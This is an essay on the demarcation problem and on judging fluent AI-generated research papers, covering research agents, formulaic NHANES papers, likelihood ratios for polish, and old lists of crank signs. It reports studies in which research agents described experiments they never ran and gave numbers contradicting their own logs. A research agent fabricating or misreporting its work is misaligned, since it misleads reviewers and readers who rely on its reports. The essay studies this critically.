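# The demarcation problem and the judging of fluent AI-generated research

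## The demarcation problem and the kinds of faulty research

The demarcation problem is how to distinguish science from pseudoscience, meaning doctrines that fail scientific standards but whose main proponents present them as science. Philosophers have worked on it under that name since the 1930s, mostly with old and well-known doctrines in mind, such as astrology and creationism. Now that AI systems write whole research papers, people also face the problem when they must decide how far to believe a single paper by an author they have never heard of. The reader might be a moderator at a preprint server (a website that posts papers before peer review), a journal's reviewer, a reporter or a patient. The paper has an abstract, equations, plots, forty references and no grammatical errors, and a machine may have produced all of it.

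### How a research agent makes a paper

A research agent is an AI system that plans a study, runs it and writes the paper with little human help. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes these agents from AI assistants, which help with a literature search or a draft under a scientist's close direction. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, treats assistants and agents as points on a continuum of autonomy, and a reader can rarely tell from the finished paper how autonomous the system was.

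One well-documented example is The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI built with university researchers. It works on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on computers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. A person names a subfield. The system builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan, then searches a literature database and discards any idea too close to published work. Next it writes code, runs the experiments and tries variations on the best-performing version, writing notes after each run in the style of a laboratory journal. It uses the notes and plots to fill in a blank conference template, section by section. It then searches the literature database again, for up to twenty rounds, for works to cite, and writes a justification for each candidate. Finally,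 an automated reviewer scores the paper.

A scientist usually reads first and lets the reading shape the question, whereas this system adds most of its citations to fit a manuscript that already exists. Yamada and colleagues list inaccurate citations among its common failures, along with code that does not implement the idea in the text. Even so, one of the three papers that the team selected for a conference workshop scored well enough to be accepted. The method has also been used outside machine learning. *Closing the empirical loop* (2025) describes agents that developed three psychology studies with human participants and typeset the manuscripts, one of them 31 pages long.

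### The problem and the people who need an answer

The philosopher Karl Popper introduced the German term *Abgrenzungsproblem* (demarcation problem) in a short text of 1933. *Science and Pseudo-Science*, Sven Ove Hansson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008, revised 2025), traces how its meaning changed. Popper at first wanted a criterion to tell empirical science from metaphysics, and he did not mention pseudoscience in that text or in his book of 1935. In a 1957 lecture, however, he said he had been trying since 1919 to distinguish science from "pseudo-science". Most later writers have taken up this second distinction.

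Hansson thinks the word "demarcation", which comes from border-making, is misleading. Once surveyors have put up boundary stones, anybody can see which country a tree stands in, but people usually need to know a subject to tell which side of the line a claim falls on.

Many people still have to decide which claims count as science. In 1981 defenders of science education used Popper's criterion successfully in an American court against creationists. School authorities decide what belongs in a biology lesson. Health insurers decide what to pay for, and their decisions differ. Bárdos and Tuboly (2025), in *Science, Pseudoscience, and the Demarcation Problem*, note that social insurance partly covers homeopathy in Germany but not in Hungary. They also recall the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons, who announced in 1989 that they had produced cold fusion, a nuclear reaction at room temperature.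 Funders redirected millions of dollars to the University of Utah, where the two worked, and stopped when other laboratories could not reproduce the result. Journal editors take smaller risks of the same kind every week, since other researchers will build on what they print.

The proposed criteria fall into four families that a reader might put to use:

- Lists of warning signs describe how cranks work, a crank being a person who persistently promotes a claimed breakthrough without engaging with the field's objections.
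- Popper's own criterion, falsifiability, requires that some possible observation would contradict the claim.
- Imre Lakatos judged whole research programmes, series of theories that share a protected core of assumptions, by whether each new version makes surprising predictions that come true.
- The sociologist Robert Merton looked to community norms, the shared rules by which scientists publish, criticise and answer for claims.

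None of these has won general assent, and the philosopher Larry Laudan argued in 1983 that the problem has no solution.

### Three biochemists

Hansson starts from a definition on which a statement is pseudoscientific if it is not scientific and belongs to an unscientific doctrine that its leading advocates try to pass off as science. He suggests a more exact test for the first condition, which is whether the statement conflicts with the most reliable knowledge currently available on its subject. Under this test, verdicts can change over time. Newton's theory of gravity was excellent science in the nineteenth century, but someone who insisted today that it was strictly valid, and not just a very good approximation, would be doing pseudoscience.

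A passage is pseudoscience only if it meets both conditions. If an otherwise reliable chemistry book describes the structure of DNA wrongly, the description is unscientific, but it is not pseudoscience because it is not part of a doctrine. A correct description of DNA in a creationist book is not pseudoscience either, because the book promotes a doctrine but makes no error on this point.

Hansson imagines three biochemists to show what the doctrine adds. The first concludes from an experiment that a certain protein has an essential role in muscle contraction, but her colleagues agree that an experimental error misled her. The second performs one sloppy experiment after another and takes each to show that a particular protein has a role in muscle contraction that other scientists do not accept. The third performs sloppy experiments in several areas, including the first biochemist's muscle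 experiment, but promotes no unorthodox theory.

In common usage, only the biochemist with the favourite protein is a pseudoscientist. The one who made a single mistake did some bad science, and the one who is careless everywhere but has no theory to promote did a lot of it. The pseudoscientist differs from both by making a sustained effort to promote a standpoint that lacks scientific legitimacy. Carelessness cannot be the criterion, because the biochemist without a theory is just as careless.

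Bárdos and Tuboly suspect that bad science shades into pseudoscience. They quote the historian Michael Gordin, who holds that "pseudoscience" is always a label for somebody else's belief and marks only a disagreement about what the right science is. Hansson answers that the two differ in how people respond to objections after making a mistake. A palaeontologist who mistakes an early Jurassic dinosaur's thigh bone for a mammal's will discuss her colleagues' objections and probably give way if they are good enough. A creationist who believes that people lived alongside *Tyrannosaurus* has a stock of evasions ready, and ordinary scientific argument has little effect on him. If that is right, the distinction is useful even if the boundary is blurred, because a critic can use it to judge whether an objection is likely to do any good.

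### Four kinds of faulty paper

The biochemists' classification helps to sort bad AI-generated papers once fraud is a separate category. The four kinds are then honest error, fraud, AI slop and pseudoscience.

Honest error covers work that somebody meant to do properly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the central question of each of two unpublished research papers, with six days and several thousand dollars' worth of computing for each. The agent did all the engineering unaided, but the original authors reviewed its two papers and rejected both without hesitation. One recurring fault, which would be familiar to any supervisor, was that the agent tested its ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, found no effect, and presented that as a finding, although tests that small could easily have missed a real effect.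 The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers, so they may have been biased, but this fault does not depend on their preferences.

Fraud is the deliberate fabrication of evidence. Although a scientist who invents data to further a career is unscientific and pretends to be scientific, Hansson does not call this pseudoscience, because it seldom involves a deviant doctrine. Such scientists tend to want results that agree with established theory, because surprising results bring scrutiny. Readers should therefore not trust a finding merely because everyone expected it.

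Research agents produce papers that look much like fraud. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and set the conditions a good one must meet. Nine leading agents each wrote 15 follow-ups, taking about fourteen hours per paper on average. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed the integrity check, most often because the agent had described work it never did or reported numbers that contradicted its own logs. The agents' instructions required every number to trace to a log.

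A single failed item was enough to fail a paper, so the 114 may include lesser lapses as well as invented experiments. The judge was also an AI, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the best integrity record of the nine agents, passing on 11 of its 15 papers. That makes the ranking of the agents somewhat suspect. The overall pattern is harder to dismiss, since six of the nine agents never passed the check.

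AI slop is machine-made text of little value that someone mass-produces with little checking. Its producer most resembles the biochemist who is careless about everything and has no thesis to defend. If a critic refutes one paper, the producer loses nothing and can submit the next.

When someone with a deviant doctrine uses an AI system to write it up, the result is pseudoscience in Hansson's sense. *PseudoBench* (2026) tests how readily research agents package such claims as formal papers. Promoters of pseudoscience have long held conferences and founded journals and associations with the outward features of science and none of its quality control, which the historian of science Naomi Oreskes calls "facsimile science". Creating a facsimile journal takes people, money and years, but an AI system can now produce a facsimile paper, with a methods section, error bars and a bibliography, in an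 afternoon or a night of computing.

### Papers that may be true and are still useless

The best-studied group of low-value papers uses public health data. The US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects interview answers, examination results and laboratory samples from about 10,000 people in each two-year cycle, and anyone can download the data straight into statistical software. A formulaic NHANES paper uses a standard regression to report an association between one predictor, such as a vitamin level, and one health condition, such as depression. *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries* (Suchak, Aliu and colleagues, 2025) found 341 papers of this type. Journals published about four a year from 2014 to 2021, and 190 in 2024 by early October.

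Part of the problem is the number of possible tests. Researchers usually call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. The 341 papers covered 169 predictors and 138 conditions, or 23,322 possible pairs. Even if no pair had a real connection, a person who tested them all would expect about 1,170 significant results, each enough for a paper. Statisticians correct for this by demanding stronger evidence as the number of tests grows, but an author who publishes one pair at a time never has to. Suchak and colleagues applied such a correction to 28 associations with depression that had appeared in separate papers, and 13 remained significant. They concede that the right number of tests to correct for is debatable.

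Choosing which years to analyze also gives an author more chances to find a link. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, 10 used only part of the available data. Two of them linked the index to diabetes, one using data from 2003 to 2018 and the other from 2017 to 2020, although the survey had data from 1999 to 2020.

Thirteen of the 28 depression findings remained significant, though, and the other 15 are not necessarily false. The data are real, and in most cases nobody has shown that the authors invented anything. But such a paper contributes little, because depression has many interacting causes and one more isolated correlate hardly helps anyone to understand or treat it. Some of the papers do not even offer a new correlate. *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era* (Maupin, Suchak and colleagues, 2025) identifies 411 NHANES papers that shared their exposure,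 outcome and population with at least one other paper. Journals published the link between a dietary and lifestyle score and chronic kidney disease six times in one year.

Such papers do harm by outnumbering more careful work. Maupin and colleagues describe a careful NHANES study in which the link between low vitamin D and depression disappeared once the researchers accounted for diet quality and food security. Three simpler papers report the link as a finding. When Maupin and colleagues checked, those three had 30 citations in total, while the careful study had 2. A reader from outside the field who relies on the balance of the literature will reach the wrong conclusion.

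How much AI has contributed to this is less certain than the titles of these studies suggest, because the evidence is mostly about timing. Spick, Onoja and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity*, projected the trend of 2014 to 2022 forward and found nine health datasets with far more papers than expected. These datasets accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, 11,577 more than forecast. Language models spread in the same years, but so did ready-made software for extracting the data, and paper mills, which sell manuscripts to academics, were already operating. Maupin and colleagues did show that such papers are easy to produce with AI. They used ordinary chatbots to turn published NHANES papers into three fake new ones, in about two hours each, and a leading plagiarism detector did not flag them. There is also a case for honest research of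 this kind. Ide and Nakayama (2026), in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny*, share the worry about quality but stress that open NHANES data have given researchers valuable opportunities for exploratory work.

### Bullshit, and whether a machine can produce it

Philosophers use "bullshit" as a technical term for writing that aims at something other than truth. In a 1986 essay, the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined it by indifference to how things really are. An honest person says what he believes and a liar says what he believes to be false, so both pay attention to what is true, whereas a bullshitter does not.

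Moberger (2020), in *Bullshit, Pseudoscience and Pseudophilosophy*, argues that pseudoscience is bullshit with scientific pretensions. He has to widen Frankfurt's idea of bullshit as indifference to truth, since many astrologers are sincere and care whether astrology is true. In his view, they don't take enough care in finding out. He therefore defines bullshit as "a culpable lack of epistemic conscientiousness", and suggests looking for systematic use of cherry-picking, straw men and similar fallacies. Fraud falls outside the definition, because a person who fabricates evidence must have a view of what the real evidence is.

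Moberger and Hansson seem to disagree about the biochemist who is careless about everything. Hansson calls her work bad science because she has no doctrine, but Moberger's definition appears to make it pseudoscience if her carelessness is bad enough and her own fault. They seem to differ over slop in the same way. Hansson's usage is more practical for judging papers, because slop and pseudoscience call for different responses. Someone who believes a doctrine may keep answering critics for years, while someone who produced slop has usually lost interest in the paper.

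Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that language models can bullshit. They distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an active attempt to deceive the reader about what the speaker is doing, from soft bullshit, which requires only indifference to truth. They argue that the output of programs like ChatGPT is at least soft bullshit, because the programs cannot be concerned with truth and their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact.

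An obvious objection to calling a program's output bullshit is that the term assigns blame. Moberger excuses an actor reciting a script and a person in acute psychosis, who temporarily cannot respond to reasons. If a program cannot care about truth, it should be excused too. But research agents do respond to reasons up to a point, which makes even that premise harder to accept. The agent that Kirgis and colleagues tested put its drafts through dozens of rounds of AI review, which caught many of the faults that human reviewers later raised. The agent mostly responded by adding caveats to its existing findings.

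The same question applies to the papers that Lee and colleagues failed for integrity. When a human scientist reports a number that her own records contradict, we want to know whether she knew. Readers can check whether the logs support a number in an agent's paper, but they can't tell whether an unsupported number is an error, a lie or bullshit, because there is no agreed way to determine what an agent knew. It is easier to blame the person who submits the paper, who can respond to reasons and could have checked the logs.

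Frankfurt's idea does fit one kind of paper. He remarks that bullshit "need not be false", in a passage that the linguistics blog Language Log quotes in a post also titled *ChatGPT is bullshit*. The bullshitter misrepresents what he is really doing. An author does this by searching survey data for any publishable correlation and writing it up as an inquiry into depression, even if the correlation is real.

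### One paper in place of a doctrine

Moberger holds that whether a thesis is bullshit depends on how people came to accept it and pass it on, not on its content. The belief that the Earth is flat is bullshit now but was presumably reasonable in prehistory, and nobody could tell the two cases apart from the sentence alone. Hansson's three biochemists raise the same difficulty, because a paper reporting the muscle experiment could have come from any of them. With only the paper, a reader could not tell whether its author had made one mistake, was careless in all her work or was campaigning for a theory. To find out, the reader would need the author's other papers and her replies to critics. Neither is available when the author is unknown or is a research agent with no career to look up.

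Philosophers developed most of their criteria for things much larger than a paper, such as whole fields, and their successes are also at that scale. Hansson observes that scholars agree almost unanimously that astrology, homeopathy, dowsing and creationism are pseudosciences, but disagree almost completely on the general criteria. Their agreement on these cases helps in judging a paper on dowsing, but not a new result in plasma physics on which no community has yet formed a view.

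A reader has to adapt each criterion before applying it to a single paper. Popper's needs the least adapting, because he applied it to statements, and a paper is full of them. Lakatos compared earlier and later versions of a theory, so the reader has to find the line of work that the paper continues, if there is one. Merton's norms describe how a community behaves, so the reader must find out whether anyone will share the data and answer a critic. The lists of warning signs describe people who spend years promoting one idea, and some of the signs will never appear in a single paper, especially one that a language model has polished.

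## What good prose tells a reader about the research

Before language models, a reader could learn something about an author's training from a paper's fluency, meaning its grammar, structure, technical vocabulary and citations. Authors learned to write this way over years of reading papers in their field and rewriting drafts that supervisors and referees had sent back. In those years they also learned which experiments need a control and which objections a colleague will raise first. Good prose did not make research reliable, but the two tended to go together because authors learned both through the same training. Someone without that training can now get the prose from a language model.

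### One look at an abstract

In 1991, the physicist Paul Ginsparg founded arXiv, a preprint server used mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. Its moderators screen papers but do not referee them. Ginsparg told Singh (2025) that an experienced moderator could apply a "one look approximation to peer review", scanning a paper for signs that its author did not know the field's literature and methods. The moderator did not object to new ideas, but a paper announcing that Einstein was wrong would usually fail because its author typically showed no understanding of why the claim was improbable and ignored the work that had already dealt with it.

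Ginsparg says that skimming no longer works for judging machine-written papers. The abstract and any single paragraph can seem reasonable, and the problems appear only when a reader tries to follow the logic. Such papers make grand claims at the start, often "never even get back to them in the conclusion", and leave out large steps of the argument. Moderators who used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day cannot check every paper for these faults.

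Ginsparg's son showed him how little effort such a paper takes by asking a chatbot how to publicize "my new theory of the universe". In under five minutes, with no technical content from him, the chatbot produced a complete paper with figures and references, along with instructions for submitting it to arXiv. In September 2025 arXiv received a record 26,000 submissions. Its rejection rate had climbed sharply since 2023, mainly because of new submitters, and it has since tightened its rules for some computer science papers. The rejections show that moderators still catch many bad papers, but not how many they miss.

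### How much a sign is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how far a sign such as polish should change a reader's mind. It is the share of sound work that has the sign divided by the share of unsound work that has it. In an invented example, 20 of the 100 papers on a moderator's list are sound, and 90% of the sound papers and 30% of the unsound ones are polished. The likelihood ratio is 90 divided by 30, or 3. The list has 18 polished papers that are sound and 24 that are not, so a polished paper has about a 43% chance of being sound. Multiplying the initial odds of soundness, 1 to 4, by the ratio gives 3 to 4, which is the same chance.

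Now suppose everyone who writes an unsound paper uses a language model, and 90% of those papers are polished too. There are still 18 polished sound papers, but now 72 polished unsound ones, so the chance that a polished paper is sound is 18 in 90, the same 20% the moderator started with. The likelihood ratio is 1, so polish doesn't help her judge whether a paper is sound.

Rough prose also becomes uninformative, which may matter more to a moderator looking for papers to reject. Only 2 of the 58 rough papers on the first list were sound, so she could reject them at a glance and seldom be wrong. On the second list, 2 of the 10 rough papers are sound, again 20%. If easier writing also doubles the number of unsound papers, from 80 to 160, a paper's chance of being sound drops to 11%, whether or not it is polished.

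Ginsparg told Singh that the signal "could be inverted". If so, the likelihood ratio would be below 1, and polished prose would be a reason to doubt the research.

### Two million preprints

Ginsparg also co-authored the largest study of the question, *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints posted between January 2018 and June 2024 on arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and the humanities). To detect AI writing, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, then compared the two versions to find which words the model favoured. From the words in a later abstract, they estimated what share of its sentences a model had written or altered, and they counted the paper as assisted if the estimate was above 10%. Mathijs de Vaan, who led the study,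 puts AI-generated writing at around 30% of arXiv papers by 2024 in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers article *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question*.

The team counted authors as adopting AI from their first AI-assisted paper and compared their output with that of similar authors who had no such paper. Relative to that group, adopters' output rose by 36% on arXiv, 53% on bioRxiv and 60% on SSRN. The gains ranged from 23.7% for authors on arXiv with Caucasian names and jobs in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors on bioRxiv with Asian names and jobs in Asia. When the team raised the detection threshold to 50%, the gain on bioRxiv fell to 16%. Kusumegi and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter threshold putting real AI users in the comparison group.

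To study quality, they gave each abstract a complexity score, the reverse of a standard readability formula:

complexity = 1.015 × (words per sentence) + 84.6 × (syllables per word) − 206.8

They then checked whether a peer-reviewed journal or conference had published each preprint from 2023 onwards by June 2024. The more complex papers were more likely to have been accepted if they showed no detected AI use, but less likely if they were AI-assisted. The team found the same reversal at ICLR 2024, a machine learning conference, where they used reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions instead of publication. They also found it when they counted promotional words.

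The reversal is real in these data but small. Older preprints have had longer to reach a journal, and fields differ in how much they publish, so the study's supplement also gives results that adjust for month and field. After this adjustment, an arXiv abstract that scores 50 points higher than another, which takes about 0.6 extra syllables per word, has roughly 10% higher odds of publication if no AI was detected and 10% lower odds if the paper was AI-assisted. Without the adjustment, the differences are about 22% and 36%. The study therefore gives good reason to stop treating elaborate prose as a good sign, but much weaker reason to treat it as a bad one.

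Detector errors could explain part of the effect, especially because the team computed the detection and complexity scores from the same abstract. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) warns that detectors wrongly flag formal, non-native and heavily edited prose. If people who write stiff, formal English also have more trouble getting into journals, a detector that mistakes their papers for AI-assisted ones will make AI look worse than it is.

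Missed cases could bias the result too. Kusumegi and colleagues concede that they almost certainly miss authors who edit a model's text heavily. Those authors are counted as unassisted, so people who pasted the text in with little editing make up a larger share of the assisted group. Within that group, the most complex abstracts may be the least edited, which would make complexity a sign of haste. The team got similar results when they repeated the analysis using two other language models to rewrite the text. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to one model's word choices, but these checks don't help detect heavily edited text.

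### What publication can stand in for

Publication shows that an editor, usually advised by reviewers who know the field, found a paper acceptable. Hardly any other measure is available for a study of hundreds of thousands of preprints. But an unpublished preprint may be sound but dull, still under review, or never submitted to a journal. If reviewers have come to dislike the style of chatbots, they may also reject sound papers for it, and a reversal could appear without any difference in the research.

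Publication does not guarantee soundness either. Hahn (2026), in *Is AI killing scientific reform?*, cites evidence that publication decisions are "surprisingly poor indicators of scientific quality". The blog post *Theoretical Physics Slop* describes a recent case in which *Physics Letters B* published an article based on original work by OpenAI's GPT-5. The physicist Jonathan Oppenheim took some time to work through the article and concluded that it was nonsense. He expects more papers that "pass peer review because they look technically correct".

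A journal's files are more informative because they include rejected papers. In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial AI detector over the abstracts of nearly 7,000 submissions to the management journal *Organization Science*. Among submissions that arrived after ChatGPT's release, editors rejected 69.6% of the most heavily AI-written papers without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7% of papers with little or no AI writing. The editors probably did not know which papers were heavily AI-written.

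These figures give a rough likelihood ratio from real data. The editors had invited revisions of 485 papers, and 15 of those, or 3.1%, were in the most heavily AI-written group. Of the other 4,230 papers, 458 were in that group, or 10.8%. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a ratio of about 0.3, so at this journal heavy AI writing was a sign that a paper was less likely to be invited for revision. This may reflect differences between authors more than the use of AI. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same authors that had more and less AI writing, the difference in editors' decisions was no longer significant.

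The two studies also differ on what good prose is. Both use the same readability formula and find AI-assisted abstracts harder to read. Kusumegi and colleagues treat difficulty as a traditional mark of merit, whereas Gartenberg and colleagues treat it as bad writing. Neither study measures fluency as a whole.

### Convincing and true

Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, state the problem in general terms. They write T for the proposition that a piece of work achieves what it claims, and C for the proposition that it convinces the people who evaluate it. Readers can observe only C. How much they learn about T depends on a likelihood ratio:

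P(C given T) / P(C given not T)

How strongly convincing prose supports a claim depends on how often work convinces people when its claim is true, divided by how often it does so when its claim is false. Good work usually looks good, so the first rate is normally close to 1 and the ratio depends almost entirely on the second. Generative AI raises the second rate. Once the two rates are equal, the ratio is 1 and looking convincing is no evidence that a claim is true.

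"Phantom evidence" is a term for the gap between the evidence readers think they have and the evidence they do have. Language models seldom write incoherent text, but a coherent technical paper can seem like one success among a million possible texts, and so too unlikely to exist without real research behind it. In one illustration, a reader puts the chance of a convincing false result at one in a million when the true rate is one in 50. If 90% of genuine results are convincing, the reader thinks the likelihood ratio is 900,000 when it is 45. If somebody makes 20 independent attempts and shows only the best, the chance of at least one convincing false result rises to 33%, and the actual ratio falls to 2.7.

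Kamitani and Shirakawa add that polishing cannot create evidence. Information about the world enters a study through its data. Later writing can preserve or lose that information, but cannot add to it unless the writer has another source.

The paper has less to offer on the empirical question of whether AI has broken the link between how convincing research is and whether it is true. It cites a 2023 experiment in which reviewers mistook 32% of ChatGPT's abstracts for genuine ones and correctly identified the rest, though the model is now very old. The experiment tested whether people could recognize a machine's writing, but a machine can also write up sound work. Kamitani and Shirakawa do not measure how often false papers convince their readers, and most of their numbers are illustrative.

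The answer also depends on who is judging, and how closely. The argument is persuasive for a moderator's single look, and it fits what Ginsparg reports, but it fits closer reading less well. The editors of *Organization Science* turned away AI-heavy papers at a higher rate than others, and the researchers who reviewed an agent's two papers for Kirgis and colleagues rejected both. Kamitani and Shirakawa can accommodate this, because C depends on the test. Their main example comes from their own field, reconstructing what a person saw from recordings of brain activity. If judges ask only whether the reconstructed image looks realistic, perhaps 95% of genuine reconstructions and 90% of spurious ones will pass, a ratio of 1.06. If the image has to be matched to the right picture among 100 candidates, about 90% of genuine ones and 1% of spurious ones will pass, a ratio of 90.

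Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that even as models improve, how convincing a paper is will track whether it is true only if developers train the models against a check that appearance alone cannot satisfy. Such a check is easier to arrange in mathematics, where a computer can verify a proof, than in epidemiology. Better research agents might well produce a larger share of sound papers. Readers would then have reason to trust those agents more, but they would have to base that trust on the agents' record, because the sound and unsound papers would still read alike.

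### Authors who write in a second language

Judging papers by their prose also led to mistakes. Two of the roughly written papers on the moderator's first list were sound. Many such papers come from researchers who know their subject well but write poor English, which obscures some of what their data show. A language model can correct the English so that reviewers judge the research.

Some evidence suggests that this is happening. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 69,209 health informatics papers and found that AI-assisted papers more often had first authors based outside English-speaking countries. Assisted papers were not consistently cited more or less than others over equal periods after publication. The study covered only published papers, so it cannot show how many poor ones reviewers rejected, and citations measure attention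 more than soundness. Output figures from Kusumegi and colleagues show a similar pattern. On bioRxiv, the gain was 89% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 40% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries.

Writing more papers does not guarantee a fairer reading, however. *Organization Science* rejected papers without review at a rate about 32 percentage points higher for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries than for other teams, and Gartenberg and colleagues found no sign that AI writing narrowed the gap. The papers' topics and methods may explain some of the gap, and a team's location is a crude measure of its English proficiency.

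A reviewer who marks papers down for sounding like a chatbot will treat some of these authors unfairly, and one who relies on the reputation of the author's university instead may be unfair to the same people. Ginsparg's description of what goes wrong suggests a fairer start. A reader can take the main claim in the abstract, find where the paper argues for it, and check whether the conclusion returns to it. This takes longer than a glance, but it holds every author to the same standard, whether a person or an AI wrote the sentences.

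## The signs of crank work and which of them still help

Scientists were listing the signs of bad work long before chatbots, often because strangers kept sending them manuscripts. The lists overlap a good deal and differ mainly in whether the reader has to examine an experiment, a person or a text.

### Lists about experiments, people and texts

*Pathological Science* (Langmuir, 1968), the transcript of a 1953 talk by the chemist and Nobel laureate Irving Langmuir, describes honest researchers who fooled themselves. At Columbia University, Langmuir watched a physicist named Barnes count faint flashes on a screen in a dark room. Barnes believed that the count jumped at certain voltages, and that an error of a hundredth of a volt was enough to lose the effect. Langmuir had an assistant change the voltage without telling Barnes, and found that the counts did not depend on the voltage. When Langmuir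 told him so, Barnes immediately blamed gas in the tube.

Langmuir drew six symptoms from this and similar cases. The cause is barely detectable, and making it stronger does not make the effect bigger. The effect is close to the limit of detection. The researchers claim great accuracy, offer fantastic theories and answer criticism with excuses invented on the spot. The ratio of supporters to critics climbs to about 50% and then falls to nothing. This rise and fall takes years, so it can't help with a new paper, but a reader can check any experimental report for a tiny effect that doesn't depend on the strength of its cause.

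The science writer Martin Gardner's signs of crank work describe the person who produces it. They appear in his 1952 book, later renamed *Fads and Fallacies in the Name of Science*, which became a classic among sceptics, as Michael Shermer recounts in Scientific American's *Hermits and Cranks* (2002). Gardner's main sign is isolation. The crank either doesn't submit his work to recognized journals or has it rejected, so he speaks to societies that he founded himself. Gardner also saw a tendency to paranoia and listed five forms of it, in pages reprinted in *Gardner on Pseudo-scientists* (2010). The crank thinks he is a genius, thinks his colleagues are blockheads, believes that they persecute him, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and writes in jargon he has coined.

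Other authors turned such traits into scores. In *A Measure for Crackpots* (1962), Fred Gruenberger applied 13 items to recognized scientists, discredited crackpots and, as a debatable group in between, advocates of extrasensory perception. The items cover both the work, such as public verifiability and controlled experiments, and the person, such as humility, paranoia and the "Fulton non sequitur". This is the argument that because people laughed at Robert Fulton's steamboat and he was right, the man they are laughing at now must be right too.

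In 1998 the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote *The Crackpot Index*, a half-joking points system. Every author starts at −5 and gets 5 points for each word in capitals, 10 for each new term left undefined, 20 for naming something after himself and 40 for comparing himself to Galileo. The largest penalty, 50 points, is for a revolutionary theory with no concrete testable predictions.

*Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong* (2008) gives signs that can be checked from a paper's text alone. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, wrote it after several people asked him about a preprint on graph isomorphism, the problem of whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. He wanted to decide within ten minutes whether such a paper was worth reading. His quickest sign is that the authors don't use TeX, the typesetting system mathematicians favour. Most of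 the others require some knowledge of the field. The approach may conflict with a known impossibility result that the authors never mention, or the paper may build on no earlier work. What starts as a "proof" may by the end be something that only "seems to work". The techniques may look too weak for the problem.

Another of Aaronson's signs is that an argument proves too much. For example, a proof that no computer can quickly solve a certain kind of logic puzzle may use reasoning that would also apply to an easier kind that computers do solve quickly. A commenter on his post recalled pointing this out to one author, who replied that his lemma was false for the easier puzzles because a fast algorithm for them exists.

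### What each sign told a reader

Hansson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a compilation of 70 criteria from 21 published lists. That is too many to use. Two authors have proposed weighting the criteria and adding up the result, but Hansson sees no principled way to set the weights. It is more useful to ask what a reader could learn about the author from each sign. Most of the signs concerned his command of the field's language, how he handled known objections, how he saw himself and his critics, or whether he had offered anything to check.

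Misspelt names, invented jargon and the wrong typesetting system suggested that an author had read few of the field's papers. Gardner thought that most cranks could not write a paper with "even a surface resemblance to a significant study". Cranks can now produce such a paper with a chatbot. In *Various and Sundry* (2025), the mathematician Peter Woit expects language models to be "much better than the usual crackpots" at producing worthless papers in theoretical physics.

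An author who ignores a famous impossibility result probably does not know why the problem is hard. But a language model can write a paragraph about that result whether or not the argument that follows gets around it. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an unintended example in *P v NP Papers Galore* (2025). The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Fortnow usually received about one supposed proof a month, but then he received seven in two weeks. He sorted them into three types: arguments that assume a computer must search through every solution, algorithms that work on a few small cases, and philosophical or physical reinterpretations of the question.

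A reader replied in the comments that his proof belonged to none of these types. He said he had written 12 papers, explained how his method avoided the known barriers, and verified the proof in Coq, a program that checks proofs. He added that ChatGPT had found no logical errors. Another reader opened the Coq file and found that the theorem called "P_not_equal_NP" stated only "True", which is trivial to prove. The author answered that he kept the complete version elsewhere, the kind of reply Langmuir had learned to expect. He had been able to tailor his defense to Fortnow's list, and anyone can now paste Aaronson's ten signs into a chatbot and ask for a paper that shows none of them.

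Boasts and complaints of persecution are even easier to delete from a paper, though they may still appear in the emails and online posts around it. One of Fortnow's correspondents sent forty-one follow-up emails. Steven Novella, in *The New Crank Assault on Scientists* (2025), describes how cranks moved from mailing manifestos to academics, to making garish web pages, to using social media, and says that talk of conspiracy is still prominent. These signs were never much use for detecting AI slop, because its producers have no grievance.

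The lack of anything to check is the hardest fault to hide with better writing. When someone claims a fast algorithm for the hardest problems, Fortnow asks them to use it to solve standard competition puzzles or mine bitcoin.

| Sign | What it tracked | Does a language model remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misspelt names, words in capitals, odd typesetting | Time spent with the field's papers | Yes |
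| Undefined private jargon | Command of the field's vocabulary | Partly; it can add a definition that means nothing |
| No earlier work cited | Reading | Mostly, though the references may be irrelevant or invented |
| Silence about known obstacles | Knowledge of why the problem is hard | Partly; it can name an obstacle without overcoming it |
| Boasting, Galileo, persecution | The author's view of himself and his critics | Yes in the paper, less often in his emails |
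| Instant excuses | Willingness to give up the claim | No; it can produce more of them |
| An argument that proves too much | A flaw in the reasoning | No |
| An effect that ignores the strength of its cause | Whether there is an effect at all | No |
| No testable prediction | Whether the claim has checkable content | No, but it can promise "future tests" |

### One abstract, scored twice

Here is an invented abstract of the old kind:

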